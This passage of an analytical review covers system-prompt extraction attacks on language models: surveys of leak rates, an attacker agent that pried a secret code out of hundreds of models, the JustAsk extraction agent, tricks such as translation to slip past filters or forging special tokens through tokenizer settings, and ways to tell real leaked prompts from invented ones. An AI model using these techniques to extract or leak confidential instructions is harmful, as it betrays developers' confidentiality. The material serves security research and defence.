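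To compare their method with earlier ones, Das and colleagues also report exact matches on a set of role descriptions. Their requests extracted the exact text 71.5 percent of the time on Falcon-3 and 87.4 percent on Llama-3. The figures they give for PLeak, 59.5 and 72.8 percent, come from Hui and colleagues' paper, which used the original Falcon and Llama-2. The higher numbers could therefore come from better requests or from the different models.

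### Surveys of live apps

Surveys of live platforms cover many more apps, but the researchers usually cannot see the true prompts. The best-known figure is from Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They randomly sampled 5 percent of a list of about 349,000 custom GPTs, found 14,904 of the sampled GPTs still online, and report that 92.2 percent leak their instructions.

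The researchers' program sent each app a request, and they recorded the reply as 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not vulnerable. According to their description of the method, they judged the replies themselves without comparing them to the builders' actual instructions. A convincing invented prompt could therefore have counted as a leak.

The 92.2 percent also appears to come from fewer than 14,904 apps. The study gives the number and percentage of leaking apps in each of nine categories, and these imply that about 4,650 apps were tested, of which 4,318 leaked. The total is smaller mainly because the researchers tested only 200 apps from each of two catch-all categories. The sample size is less of a weakness than the scoring, because 4,650 apps is still a large sample and the rates differed little between categories, from 88.5 percent for image generators to 95.3 percent for programming apps.

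In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked their findings more carefully. They chose 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and four run by Chinese companies, and sent each request ten times. When they could reach an app's developer, they asked whether the extracted text was genuine. Otherwise, they accepted the text only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed after reading the logs separately.

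By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 apps (89 percent) leaked, and rates on individual platforms ranged from 81 to 93.5 percent. The published rates combine leaks confirmed by a developer, which is ground truth, with leaks supported only by repetition, which is indirect evidence. About 52 percent of the leaked prompts included an instruction not to disclose them.

These rates are higher than the 68 percent of exact matches that Hui and colleagues got on Poe, but the methods differed, so the gap doesn't mean that apps have become easier to extract from. Yang and colleagues count a reply as a leak if its content is consistent with the true text, even if a few words are wrong. They also used a varied collection of requests from security communities.

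### A secret code in 363 models

In their audit, NEVAN, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave each model a short system prompt containing a random 16-character code of letters and digits. In the prompt, they instructed the model never to reveal the code in any form, including poems, translations, riddles and games, and not to confirm or deny guesses. To avoid disputes over scoring, they counted an attempt as a capture only if a reply contained the code character for character.

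The models came from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues removed duplicates and versions that don't support chat, then froze the list at 363 entries on 6 October 2026.

The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, with a human researcher directing it. The software between the agent and its targets blanked out the code in every reply, so the agent learned only whether it had succeeded and couldn't use the code from one conversation in the next.

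The agent first tried a handful of prepared techniques, which captured the code from 234 models. Techniques from the research literature captured it from two more. The researcher then left the agent to work alone for about five and a half hours, and it captured the code from another 59. At least 268 of these 295 captures took a single message.

After that, the researcher and the agent tried the remaining models together in roughly 2,700 more conversations and got the code from only one. In total, they had the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 50, which the study calls pending, answered normally but never revealed the code. The remaining 17 were unusable, for example because they produced only audio or required proof of age.

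That makes 82 percent of the list, or 86 percent excluding the unusable entries. But OpenRouter's list contains many old models and gives a little-known role-playing model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users, so the results for individual developers are more useful.

| Developer | Models that never gave up the code | Models that gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4 to 5, Haiku 4.5 |
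| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, all GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, o3, both gpt-oss models |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | Grok 4.3 and 4.5 |
| Chinese developers | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, two versions of Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash |

The table leaves out some models. Meta's Muse Spark models, for instance, were among the unusable entries.

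For Anthropic, Google and xAI, the newest models kept the code secret and the older ones revealed it, with few exceptions. These companies seem to have become better at training models to keep a secret when the system prompt tells them to. OpenAI's models fit this pattern less well, since GPT-5 kept the code secret but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. Several leading open-weight models also revealed it, so newer models don't always keep the secret.

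The choice of attacker may also explain part of the pattern. The attacker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is much less capable than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and was itself one of the models that revealed the code. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used no other attacker, so they can't say how the 50 would fare against a stronger one.

The result for one version of a model also may not hold for another. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is among the 50 models whose code the agent did not capture, but the agent did capture the code from a variant called UltraSpeed. The standard version leaked part of its code at one point, but this did not count because the rule required all 16 characters. For OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the agent captured the code from the ordinary versions but not from the expensive "pro" versions. For the older o1, it captured the code from both.

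### Captures and leak rates

The 82 percent is the share of models that leaked their code at least once, not the chance that a request works. The agent moved on from each model after capturing its code and spent most of its effort on the ones that resisted. A model that leaks in nine replies out of ten and a model that leaks in one out of fifty can therefore each count as a single capture.

A model that never revealed the code could still have a leak rate above zero. The roughly 2,700 late conversations averaged about 50 for each remaining model. If a model leaked in 5 percent of conversations, the chance of seeing no leak in 50 conversations would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. At a leak rate of 1 percent, it would be about 61 percent. These figures are rough because they treat the conversations as independent and equally likely to succeed, when many were variations on ideas that had already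 failed. The 50 remaining models probably don't leak often in response to the techniques the agent tried, but occasional leaks would be easy to miss.

To estimate a leak rate, researchers have to fix the requests in advance and repeat each one the same number of times on every model, whether or not it has already worked. Dong and colleagues did this, collecting 16 replies per pair, so they could report the share that leaked. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not repeat their attempts and report no confidence intervals, but they tested more models than earlier studies using similar games, which had covered between two and ten.

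### A short code and a long prompt

Extracting a 16-character code also differs from extracting a system prompt. Applying the scoring rules to four possible replies from the railway company's chatbot shows the difference.

| Reply | Every sentence present | 90 percent of tokens in order | Exact match | Code present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt after a friendly opening | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
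| The whole prompt except the code | No | Yes | No | No |
| A French translation with the code unchanged | No | No | No | Yes |
| The code alone | No | No | No | Yes |

NEVAN would count a model as having resisted if it recited its instructions but blanked out the secret code. A business that considers the instructions its main asset would count that as a failure.

Longer prompts are also harder to copy exactly. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999 and its mistakes are independent, it will reproduce a ten-token code without error 99 percent of the time. The rate falls to 91 percent for a prompt of 97 tokens, the average on Poe, and to 1.5 percent for one of 4,200 tokens, the size of the system prompt in Anthropic's illustration of Claude Code. Nearly all copies of the 4,200-token prompt would still pass the 90 percent test, since they would typically have about four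 wrong tokens.

Hui and colleagues got fewer exact matches as they lengthened the hidden prompts by adding worked examples. Das and colleagues found that the three open-weight models they tested reproduced short prompts word for word more often than long ones, though the extracted text stayed close in meaning to the original for both.

In other respects the code is harder to extract. A system prompt consists mostly of ordinary instructions, and a model may have no reason to keep any of them confidential. The code came with detailed instructions to protect it against many of the usual tricks, and the rest of the prompt gave the model almost nothing else to do. A random string is also less predictable than prose, and Liang and colleagues found that less predictable prompts generally leak less.

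Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also point out that the code had no meaning. The system prompt didn't identify it as a password, a patient's number or the key to a paid service, so the audit can't show whether a model would guard such things more closely.

Nearly all of these tests omit the system prompts of the big consumer apps, which attract the most attention. Zhang and colleagues' comparison for Claude 3 used one, but in March 2024 that prompt was only a few hundred words long, far shorter than today's.

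## How can a real hidden prompt be told from an invented one?

Someone who extracts a prompt from a live app usually has only the model's replies to judge it by. A convincing reply can still be wrong, because chat models are good at writing system prompts. A model asked to repeat instructions it doesn't have may produce a sensible opening about who made it, followed by believable rules on safety and tone. Zhang and colleagues planned for this, noting that language models can write prompts about as well as people.

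A convincing reply may be copied from the model's context, in which case the extraction has worked. But the model may also have invented it or learned it in training, for example from another company's leaked prompt. Often the reply is a mixture. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly listed the two sentences of its hidden prompt, then added two more from the researchers' own request. Such additions are easy to remove because the questioner wrote the request, but an invented rule in the middle of a real prompt is much harder to find.

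### Agreement between attempts

The usual check is to ask again and see whether the text stays the same, as it should if the model is copying a real prompt rather than inventing one. When Yang and colleagues could not reach an app's developer, they used this check and accepted a text only if seven of ten replies agreed.

Replies can also agree when the prompt is invented. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same request produces the same reply every time. Varying the wording and allowing some randomness helps, but a model can still give one false answer to many different requests because it learned that answer in training, just as it might always give the same wrong date for a battle. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the model didn't make the text up at random, but not that the text came from the context.

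Zhang and colleagues also looked for agreement across languages, applying the translation method they used on Claude 3 to other commercial chatbots. If the translations matched, they were "somewhat confident" that they had the true prompt. The method was also a way around filters. Bing Chat gave its prompt in Japanese when the same request in English failed, probably because a filter was looking for the English text.

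One of the more persuasive matches is between ChatGPT's replies in German, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese, which all gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2022 and a current date of 1 November 2023. A model cannot learn the current date in training, so at least that line must have come from the context.

The evidence from Google's Bard is less clear. Its four replies all described a large language model from Google AI, trained on a huge amount of text, but then listed different abilities. The Spanish and French lists began with following the user's instructions thoughtfully, the German one with answering questions about current events, and the Dutch one with writing poems, code and letters. Bard may have been loosely translating a real prompt, or it may have been giving a self-description it had learned in training, which it could do in any language it knew.

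### A trained estimate of confidence

To pick the most credible reply in their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small language model. They trained it on 16,000 examples made from prompts that they had set aside for development. Each example contained all the replies extracted from one service, joined in random order. DeBERTa had to predict how much of the true prompt the first reply contained, using the other replies as evidence. If eᵢ is the reply being judged, the estimate is

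P(eᵢ) = E[f(eᵢ | π(other replies))],

where f is DeBERTa's prediction, π is a random ordering of the other replies, and E is the average over orderings. The order should not matter, so they averaged over eight of them. They treated an estimate above 90 percent as high confidence.

The main measure of the estimator was its precision, the share of accepted replies that were correct. In the main results, precision was above 90 percent on every set of prompts for five of the six models shown. For the sixth, Alpaca 7B, it was 80 percent.

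However, most of the guesses in this study were correct. For Llama-2-chat 70B, 95 percent passed the approximate score, so accepting every guess would also have given 95 percent precision. The Alpaca result is more informative because only 68 percent of the guesses passed, so the estimator's 80 percent precision suggests that it filtered out some bad ones.

Every service in the experiment had a hidden prompt, so the estimator learned that replies which agree are usually correct from data in which there was always a prompt to find. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on a service without a prompt, where it should have rejected every reply.

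### Evidence from copying and from behaviour

Peng et al. (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, argue that most stolen prompts deserve little confidence, because only the app's developer can confirm them and developers may not want to admit a leak. They propose relying instead on how models repeat text. They tested open-weight models on tasks that required repeating the input and tasks that required knowledge. They ran each task normally, then with the nouns in the input corrupted, and then with the nouns still corrupted but some middle-layer values restored from the normal run. They concluded from the changes in accuracy that a model repeating text relies on its context, not on what it learned in training.

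The researchers then wrote requests that specified which part of the context to repeat and discouraged the model from changing the format. They report that these requests extracted system prompts and conversation text from ChatGPT's website.

The finding fits what is known about how attention copies text, but it applies only when a model is actually repeating something. A model with nothing to repeat can still write something that looks like a repetition, and an outsider sees only the reply. The requests may make copying more likely, but they don't prove that a particular reply is a copy.

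Another option is to test whether the app follows the extracted prompt. Zhang and colleagues did something similar to find out which model a service was running. They gave the extracted prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose replies most resembled 20 replies from the service. This identified the right model for 72 percent of 60 services, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. In principle, the same procedure could compare candidate prompts on one model, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this. It would quickly detect a rule that affects every reply, such as always answering in French, but it would miss the railway company's ban on refunds unless someone asked about refunds.

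### Comparison with a published text

The best check is to compare the extracted prompt with the real one. Some companies publish their prompts. Others ship them inside programs that run on the user's machine, which anyone can decompile (turn back into readable code) to find the prompt.

Even when a company publishes its system prompt, the published text may not be the one in use. A prompt extracted from Claude with web search turned on should differ from the version Anthropic publishes. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic replies, xAI partly blamed a sentence in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Willison could not find that sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. A prompt accurately extracted while Grok was producing those replies would therefore have looked partly invented when compared with the published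 text.

### JustAsk and its 41 models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, relied on agreement more than any other study here. They built an AI agent, JustAsk, that extracts prompts from other models. It chooses among 28 kinds of request, 14 that take a single message and 14 that take several. For each kind s, it computes

score(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the share of past attempts of that kind that worked, nₛ is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours kinds that it has rarely tried. The agent picks the kind with the highest score and can make up to 20 attempts per model.

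To learn from its attempts, the agent needs a measure of which ones worked, but it has no true prompt to compare them with. Zheng and colleagues therefore used a consistency score, which averages two cosine similarities, one between replies to the same kind of request and one between replies to different kinds. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

By that standard, JustAsk succeeded with all 41 models it reached through OpenRouter, which Zheng and colleagues report as "100% extraction success". For 33 of the models, one message asking the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough. The success rate depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

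| Consistency score required | Models that pass (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 90.2 |
| 0.80 | 73.2 |
| 0.85 | 46.3 |

Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The lowest final score of any model was 0.715, so the threshold excluded none of them. According to the caption of the full results, the team recorded agreement between replies to the same kind of request for only two models, but the results list it for all 41.

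Only 2 percent of the extracted texts were verbatim, which amounts to one model, Grok 4.1 Fast. Another 29 percent were detailed paraphrases with specific rules. The remaining 68 percent gave the model's basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest, which almost any chat model could write about itself even without a system prompt.

Eleven of the 41 models at least sometimes named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of them never named the right one, whatever the agent asked. A company is unlikely to write a system prompt that names a rival as the model's developer, so those statements almost certainly did not come from hidden text. Zheng and colleagues think the models learned them by training on text written by other companies' models.

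The replies of one of the eleven, StepFun's Step3, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the kind of request. It still passed, with a consistency score of 0.770, apparently because its replies were otherwise similar enough to count as agreement.

The result for GPT-5.2-codex is doubtful for a different reason. The agent needed eleven messages, and in the last few it asked for a complete template, presented as a fictional example. Zheng and colleagues treat the result as a reflection of the model's real instructions, but a model that took the request literally would have made up a template.

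### Checks against known prompts

Zheng and colleagues did compare some extractions with known prompts. The similarity is again the cosine between embeddings.

| System | Where the true text came from | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Explore subagent, a helper that searches files | Decompiled program | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Prompts published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant | Open source code | 0.87 |
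| Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming assistant | Open source code | 0.67 |

*Your system prompt was never a secret* (2026), the JustAsk project's online gallery, reports a more detailed check. In March 2026, a file in the public package for Claude Code exposed the program's source code. The team compared it with their extractions from January and reported 85 to 95 percent accuracy. One extraction missed only an installation command in a list of restrictions. Another added reasons that were not in the source, and a third left out two sections and about 40 percent of the detailed rules on code style. All five prompts extracted from Claude Code had scored at least 0.90 for consistency, so a high consistency score does not mean the text is complete.

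As further evidence that their extracted prompts are real, Zheng and colleagues report that 91 percent of them state an order of priority among instructions, as the work of Wallace and colleagues would predict. But their full results mark such a ranking for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if the numbers agreed, the argument would be weak, because an invented prompt would probably follow the usual pattern too.

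They also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, but this doesn't show that consistency can distinguish a model with a hidden prompt from one without. The correlation describes how the two scores moved during conversations of several messages, and they do not say how many conversations they used. Both scores can rise together because the agent gathers more text as a conversation goes on.

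The two scores can also be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.874 for consistency in the survey of 41 models, but when Zheng and colleagues gave the model a known prompt with no instruction to protect it, the extracted text had a similarity of only 0.60 to the original. They acknowledge that consistency measures agreement, not accuracy, when there is no public text to compare with. The systems in the table all had real system prompts, so these checks show that JustAsk can recover a prompt that exists, but not what it does when there isn't one.

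### Did the models have hidden prompts?

Many of the 41 models may not have had a hidden prompt, because JustAsk reached them through an API rather than their makers' apps. Anthropic adds a special system prompt to API requests that include tools, but its documentation lists zero added tokens for requests without them. During the survey, Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote, which may have been true. Zheng and colleagues recorded this response as a partial result and kept going until they had what they counted as a success.

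OpenAI adds its own text to the context, at least for some models. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the date through the API and getting the correct one. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. He had not supplied the date, so OpenAI must have.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a longer text from the same model, including a verbosity setting of 3 out of 10. Willison asked GPT-5 about the setting without mentioning a number, and its answer was about 3 out of 10. *TO OPENAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a version with the same date and some of the same sentences, including the end of one that breaks off in Hughes's copy. Willison could not confirm the full text but thought it was probably accurate. The date is the only part that could not have come from training.

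Hidden text of this kind can be quite unlike what JustAsk reports. In a later thread on the same forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user posted the text that OpenAI supposedly adds for GPT-5.2, which is mostly about formatting, length and tone. For GPT-5.2-codex, a related model, JustAsk reports core principles, a ranking of priorities and standard refusals. The forum text is unconfirmed, and OpenAI may give the two models different instructions. JustAsk may also have recovered GPT-5.2-codex's trained habits rather than its hidden text.

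A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach models, and half of them have a hidden prompt. Of those with a prompt, 90 percent answer consistently when asked for it. So do 60 percent of those without one, because they have learned a standard description of themselves. Then

P(hidden prompt | consistent answer) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

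Consistent answers come from 45 endpoints with a prompt and 30 without one, so a consistent answer is genuine 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent chance before anyone asked. Even 60 percent is generous, because it assumes that every consistent answer from an endpoint with a prompt describes that prompt. If only 5 percent of the endpoints without a prompt answered consistently, the figure would rise to about 95 percent.

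The value of the check depends mostly on how consistent a model's answers are when it has no hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues did not measure this, and all 41 models passed their threshold. If some of those models had no hidden prompt, passing provides no evidence of whether a model has one.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how a generic guess scores, but an example in their appendix gives some idea. It compares two descriptions of an assistant that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. Neither contains anything specific beyond a company's name, yet the appendix lists their similarity as 0.891, well above the threshold.

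The score would be lower against an unusual prompt. The weakest of the older methods that Zheng and colleagues ran for comparison reached only 0.31 on Codex CLI, whose prompt is about programming. In their tests of defences, however, they built the "true" prompts from the models' earlier descriptions of themselves, so a model that ignored its prompt and described itself from memory would still produce something fairly close to it. High similarity is therefore more convincing when the true text contains rules that nobody would guess.

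### The disputed GPT-5 prompt

In August 2025, a Reddit user posted what they described as the exact system prompt and tool descriptions for GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The same text had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub a day earlier. According to Digital Trends' *‘You are ChatGPT’*, it included a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a rule against ending replies with offers of further help. Users of the technology forum Hacker News questioned whether it was authentic and whether others could reproduce it. OpenAI had not published or confirmed a prompt for GPT-5.

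Some doubters suggested that the text could be a decoy, a false prompt planted for people to find. A decoy placed in the model's context by the developer would pass most of the checks described so far, because the model would be copying real text and its replies would match however the request was worded and whatever language it used. Testing the app's behaviour might still expose the decoy, because the app would not follow the false rules. Nothing in the report indicates that OpenAI used one.

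Failure to reproduce the text would not prove it was fake either. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system that sends requests to different models, so users may have received different prompts. The forum post about the API gives a cutoff of October 2024, not June, but the API and ChatGPT may use different prompts. Pasting the disputed text into a chat and asking the model to confirm it doesn't help, because pasting puts the text in the context even if it wasn't there before.

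Even if the prompt was genuine when someone extracted it, OpenAI could have changed it the next week. Without dated confirmation from the company, the text is only a plausible candidate for the real prompt.

### The Claude "soul document"

Anthropic confirmed a text that a user recovered from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, but it was not a system prompt. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss found it while extracting the model's system prompt on release day. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections at the start of their prompts, but this time a section labeled "soul_overview" kept appearing, and it seemed unusually specific. He generated the reply ten times, and the only difference was one missing remark in parentheses.

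The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Weiss then had several instances of Claude reconstruct the document together. The result, about 14,000 tokens long, described Claude's values and character. Weiss concluded that Claude had learned the text in training and was not reading it from its context.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". She said extracted versions were not always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful". In January 2026, Anthropic released the full document as Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens in *Claude's new constitution*. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference in length does not show how much Weiss missed.

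The agreement between repeated attempts correctly suggested that there was a real text behind the replies, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the text was a hidden system prompt. The document was not in the context, so recovering it was not extraction in the usual sense. The case also makes Peng et al.'s finding harder to apply directly, because a model can reproduce a long text almost identically ten times without having it in its context.

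One way to check whether the text came from a hidden prompt or from training would be to make the same request through an API with no system prompt and no tools. If the model still produced the text, training would be the more likely source. This test works only if the provider doesn't add text of its own, and GPT-5's knowledge of the date shows that this isn't a safe assumption.

### Leaked prompts in training data

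Published leaks make it harder over time to tell a real hidden prompt from an invented one. People post extracted prompts on forums and in public code repositories, and developers collect text from the web to train new models. A model that has seen a famous prompt many times can continue it from the first few words, even when its context contains no hidden text. Developers also train models on other models' replies, which may include those models' descriptions of themselves.

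JustAsk reports signs of this in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. When the agent asked the model about its instructions, the model occasionally began with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt before correcting itself. Some fine-tuned models also produced fragments of the base model's prompt alongside their own instructions.

A match with a public text is no longer clear evidence that the text was in the context. xAI was already publishing its prompts in July 2025, four months before it released Grok 4.1 Fast. When JustAsk asked the model for its prompt, the model may have copied it from the context, but it could also have learned some of the wording in training. GPT-5's unusual term for verbosity raises the same doubt. Willison found the term in older prompts that people had extracted from ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that the new text was genuine. OpenAI may well reuse its wording, but GPT-5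 could also have learned the term from the leaked prompts.

Dates can sometimes settle whether a prompt is real. A model cannot have learned today's date or a product announced last week from its training data. JustAsk extracted text from Claude Code in January 2026, so the model cannot have learned that text from the source code that leaked in March.

The JustAsk gallery now offers 45 extracted prompts and invites users to submit more. It uses consistency to measure reliability. If later models train on the collection, they may learn its mistakes along with the genuine text. They could then consistently repeat a prompt that another model invented.

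## Can a model reveal the tags and special tokens around its messages?

A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt consists of ordinary tokens, the same ones the model uses to write replies. The markers around the prompt are harder to recover because, while some are ordinary text, others are special tokens, which a model can include in its reply without the user seeing them.

### Tags written as text

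Developers often use tags to divide a long system prompt into sections, such as a pair that marks where the safety rules begin and end. If they type the tags as text, the tokenizer (the software that turns text into tokens) handles them like any other text, so a model that copies the prompt word for word will copy the tags too.

Little is known about whether recovered prompts reproduce tags correctly, because the usual scores hardly depend on it. Zheng and colleagues compared embeddings, which probably change very little if a tag has a different name. Their text for Claude Code's Explore subagent scored very high even though its wording differed from the original. The main Claude Code agent had also collected the subagents' prompts for the researchers, so either agent could have reworded the text. Such a text can show that the subagent isn't allowed to change files, but it isn't reliable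 evidence of how the developer spelled a tag.

A user could recover every tool description and still not know what a tool call looks like. In Harmony, the published format of the gpt-oss models, tool descriptions are ordinary text, but to call a tool, the model writes the tool's name in the header of a message and ends the message with a special token reserved for calls. Other applications explain their call syntax in the system prompt, in ordinary text. The model can copy that explanation, but software that scans replies for the same syntax may run the copied example as a real call or remove it before the user sees it.

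### What happens to a special token

The tokenizer for gpt-oss is public, so anyone can see how it encodes a marker. People write the end-of-message marker as the word "end" between vertical bars and angle brackets, but the model receives only the number 200007.

| Event | What the software may do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A user types the marker's written form | Convert it to 200007 | The model receives a real end-of-message marker inside the user's message |
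| A user types the marker's written form | Encode it as plain characters | The model receives several ordinary tokens, which it can repeat |
| A user types the marker's written form | Delete it or reject the message | The model never receives it |
| The model produces 200007 | Close the message there | The user doesn't see the marker |
| The model produces 200005, the channel marker | Sort the text that follows into working notes or answer | The user sees the answer without the marker |
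| The model spells the marker in ordinary tokens | Display it like other text | The user can read it |

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, lets the programmer choose how to handle text that contains the written form of a special token. By default it raises an error, but it can also produce the real token or treat the text as plain characters. Hugging Face's tokenizers usually convert the written form into the real token unless the programmer turns this off. This helps researchers who write out whole conversations by hand, but it could let a stranger forge the end of a message. Hugging Face's library can also drop every special token when it turns a reply back into text.

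Typing a look-alike marker and asking the model about it is therefore a poor test. If the model repeats the look-alike, it has copied the user's characters, so the user learns nothing about the real marker. If it behaves as though the message were blank, the server may have deleted or converted the look-alike.

If a model tries to repeat its whole context, including the markers, it uses attention to copy each token it finds. At the end of the first message, it therefore produces the end-of-message token, 200007. The software then closes the model's own message, and in many systems also stops the model, so the copy ends at the marker the user wanted to see.

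To show the marker to the user, the model has to spell it in ordinary tokens, but the marker's number, 200007, doesn't contain its spelling. The model can get the spelling only from text in which someone wrote the marker out, either in its training data or elsewhere in the context.

### Copying, describing and guessing

A chat model that names the tags and special tokens around its messages may be copying them from its context, recalling a format from its training, such as Harmony, or guessing from conventions that many formats share. All three can produce the same answer. For instance, the "soul_overview" section that Willison describes looked as if it had been copied from the context but came from training.

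To test whether a model can reveal tags written in ordinary text, a researcher can put a tag of eight random letters around part of the system prompt and ask the model which tags the prompt contains. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such tags, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from the context.

Testing for special tokens is harder and requires an open-weight model. A researcher could build the context for gpt-oss by hand, replace the end-of-message marker with a reserved token number that Harmony does not use, turn off the automatic stop, and read the reply as raw token numbers. If the reply contains the substitute number, the model probably copied it from the context. If the reply still gives the usual marker, the model is drawing on training, because that marker is no longer in the context.

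To tell whether gpt-oss knows a Harmony marker or is guessing it, a tester also needs to ask models trained before OpenAI published Harmony what such a format might look like. If they suggest the same marker, gpt-oss could have given the correct answer without knowing Harmony.

A drawback of the swap is that a model might fail to copy the substitute only because the unfamiliar marker confused it. There is also no success rate for recovering markers to compare with the rates for prompts. Zhang and colleagues, Hui and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all scored recovered instructions, not formats.

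Developers can still run the random-tag test on a closed model, since they write the system prompt themselves. They can't run the other tests. The provider's server builds the template, so nobody outside the company can swap or remove a marker. The server also acts on any special tokens before it returns the reply as text. If the company hasn't published its format, developers have nothing to check the model's answer against.

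SpecterOps' *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm asked Claude about its own physical and logical architecture and encouraged it to find answers it didn't have. He repeated this in separate conversations to check for hallucination. But a model's context contains no information about the machines that run it unless someone has put it there. Encouraging the model to fill the gaps invites guesses, and getting the same answer in more than one conversation doesn't rule them out.

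### Notices that users find

The notices an application inserts into a conversation are usually ordinary text, so a model should be able to copy them about as easily as a system prompt. Checking the copy is harder, because the application may add a notice only under certain conditions, and it may not appear in another user's conversation.

Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 confirms that the company may add a reminder, inside named tags, to the end of a person's message in a long conversation. The prompt also makes users' reports of finding such a reminder less convincing, because a model given that prompt can read the tag's name in it and make up the contents, even if the server hasn't added a reminder.

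Details that the model could not have learned in training, such as the date OpenAI adds for GPT-5, are better evidence that it is reading its context. Willison quotes a similar passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, a notice about export controls and a suspension that came after the model's training cutoff. According to the notice, Claude has no other source of information about these events. If Claude described them with web search turned off and nobody had mentioned them, it would have to be reading the notice.

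Most findings are less clear. For example, when Nicholls copied some unusual conversations from Claude's web page, the pasted text sometimes included the line "Claude finished the response" (*What Claude Saw Below*, 2026). The page may include that line for screen readers, in which case the model never received it.

A commenter on his essay posted a Claude reply containing a block of user preferences, inside tags, about how to format web pages. The commenter doesn't say whose preferences they were, so Claude may have copied hidden text from the commenter's own settings, or it may have imitated the form of a notice and invented the contents. Both finds are single anecdotes.

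### Claude and the unfinished message

Those unusual conversations came from a behaviour that users began to report on 27 July 2026. When a message broke off unfinished, Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued it instead of answering, writing a story, a report, or a message that seemed to come from another user. The unfinished message might refer to something below that wasn't there, or consist only of a divider in markdown, which formats text using ordinary punctuation. Some replies began in the middle of a word.

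The most careful account, Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), appeared the next day. The blogger had Claude itself run 649 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and another 720 through Anthropic's API. A rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the findings and rejected two. The study is one person's work and had no outside review, but the blogger published the scripts and raw replies, so others can check it.

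An early sweep of 72 calls compared short messages by the mean length of Claude's replies.

| The whole message | Mean reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| A heading mark with no heading | 1,849 |
| A short row of hyphens, which markdown reads as a divider | 1,326 |
| A row of underscores | 666 |
| A row of equals signs | 464 |
| A row of asterisks | 254 |
| Two hyphens | 96 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The order is only approximate because there were so few calls for each message. Ten identical calls with the row of hyphens returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens.

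The results don't quite fit the blogger's conclusion that valid markdown triggers the behaviour. A row of equals signs triggered it despite not being a markdown element on its own, while two valid elements, an empty quotation and an empty numbered item, did not. Claude may instead be responding to punctuation that often opens or divides a plain-text document.

The study also tested whether some of Claude's replies began mid-word because it was exposing its chat template. Fragments of a fixed template should not depend on what the user typed. The blogger sent the start of a document header that broke off after the word "post". Claude's replies began with endings such as "_id" and "_title", which turned "post" into a longer word. Because these openings depended on the user's text, they could not have come from a fixed template.

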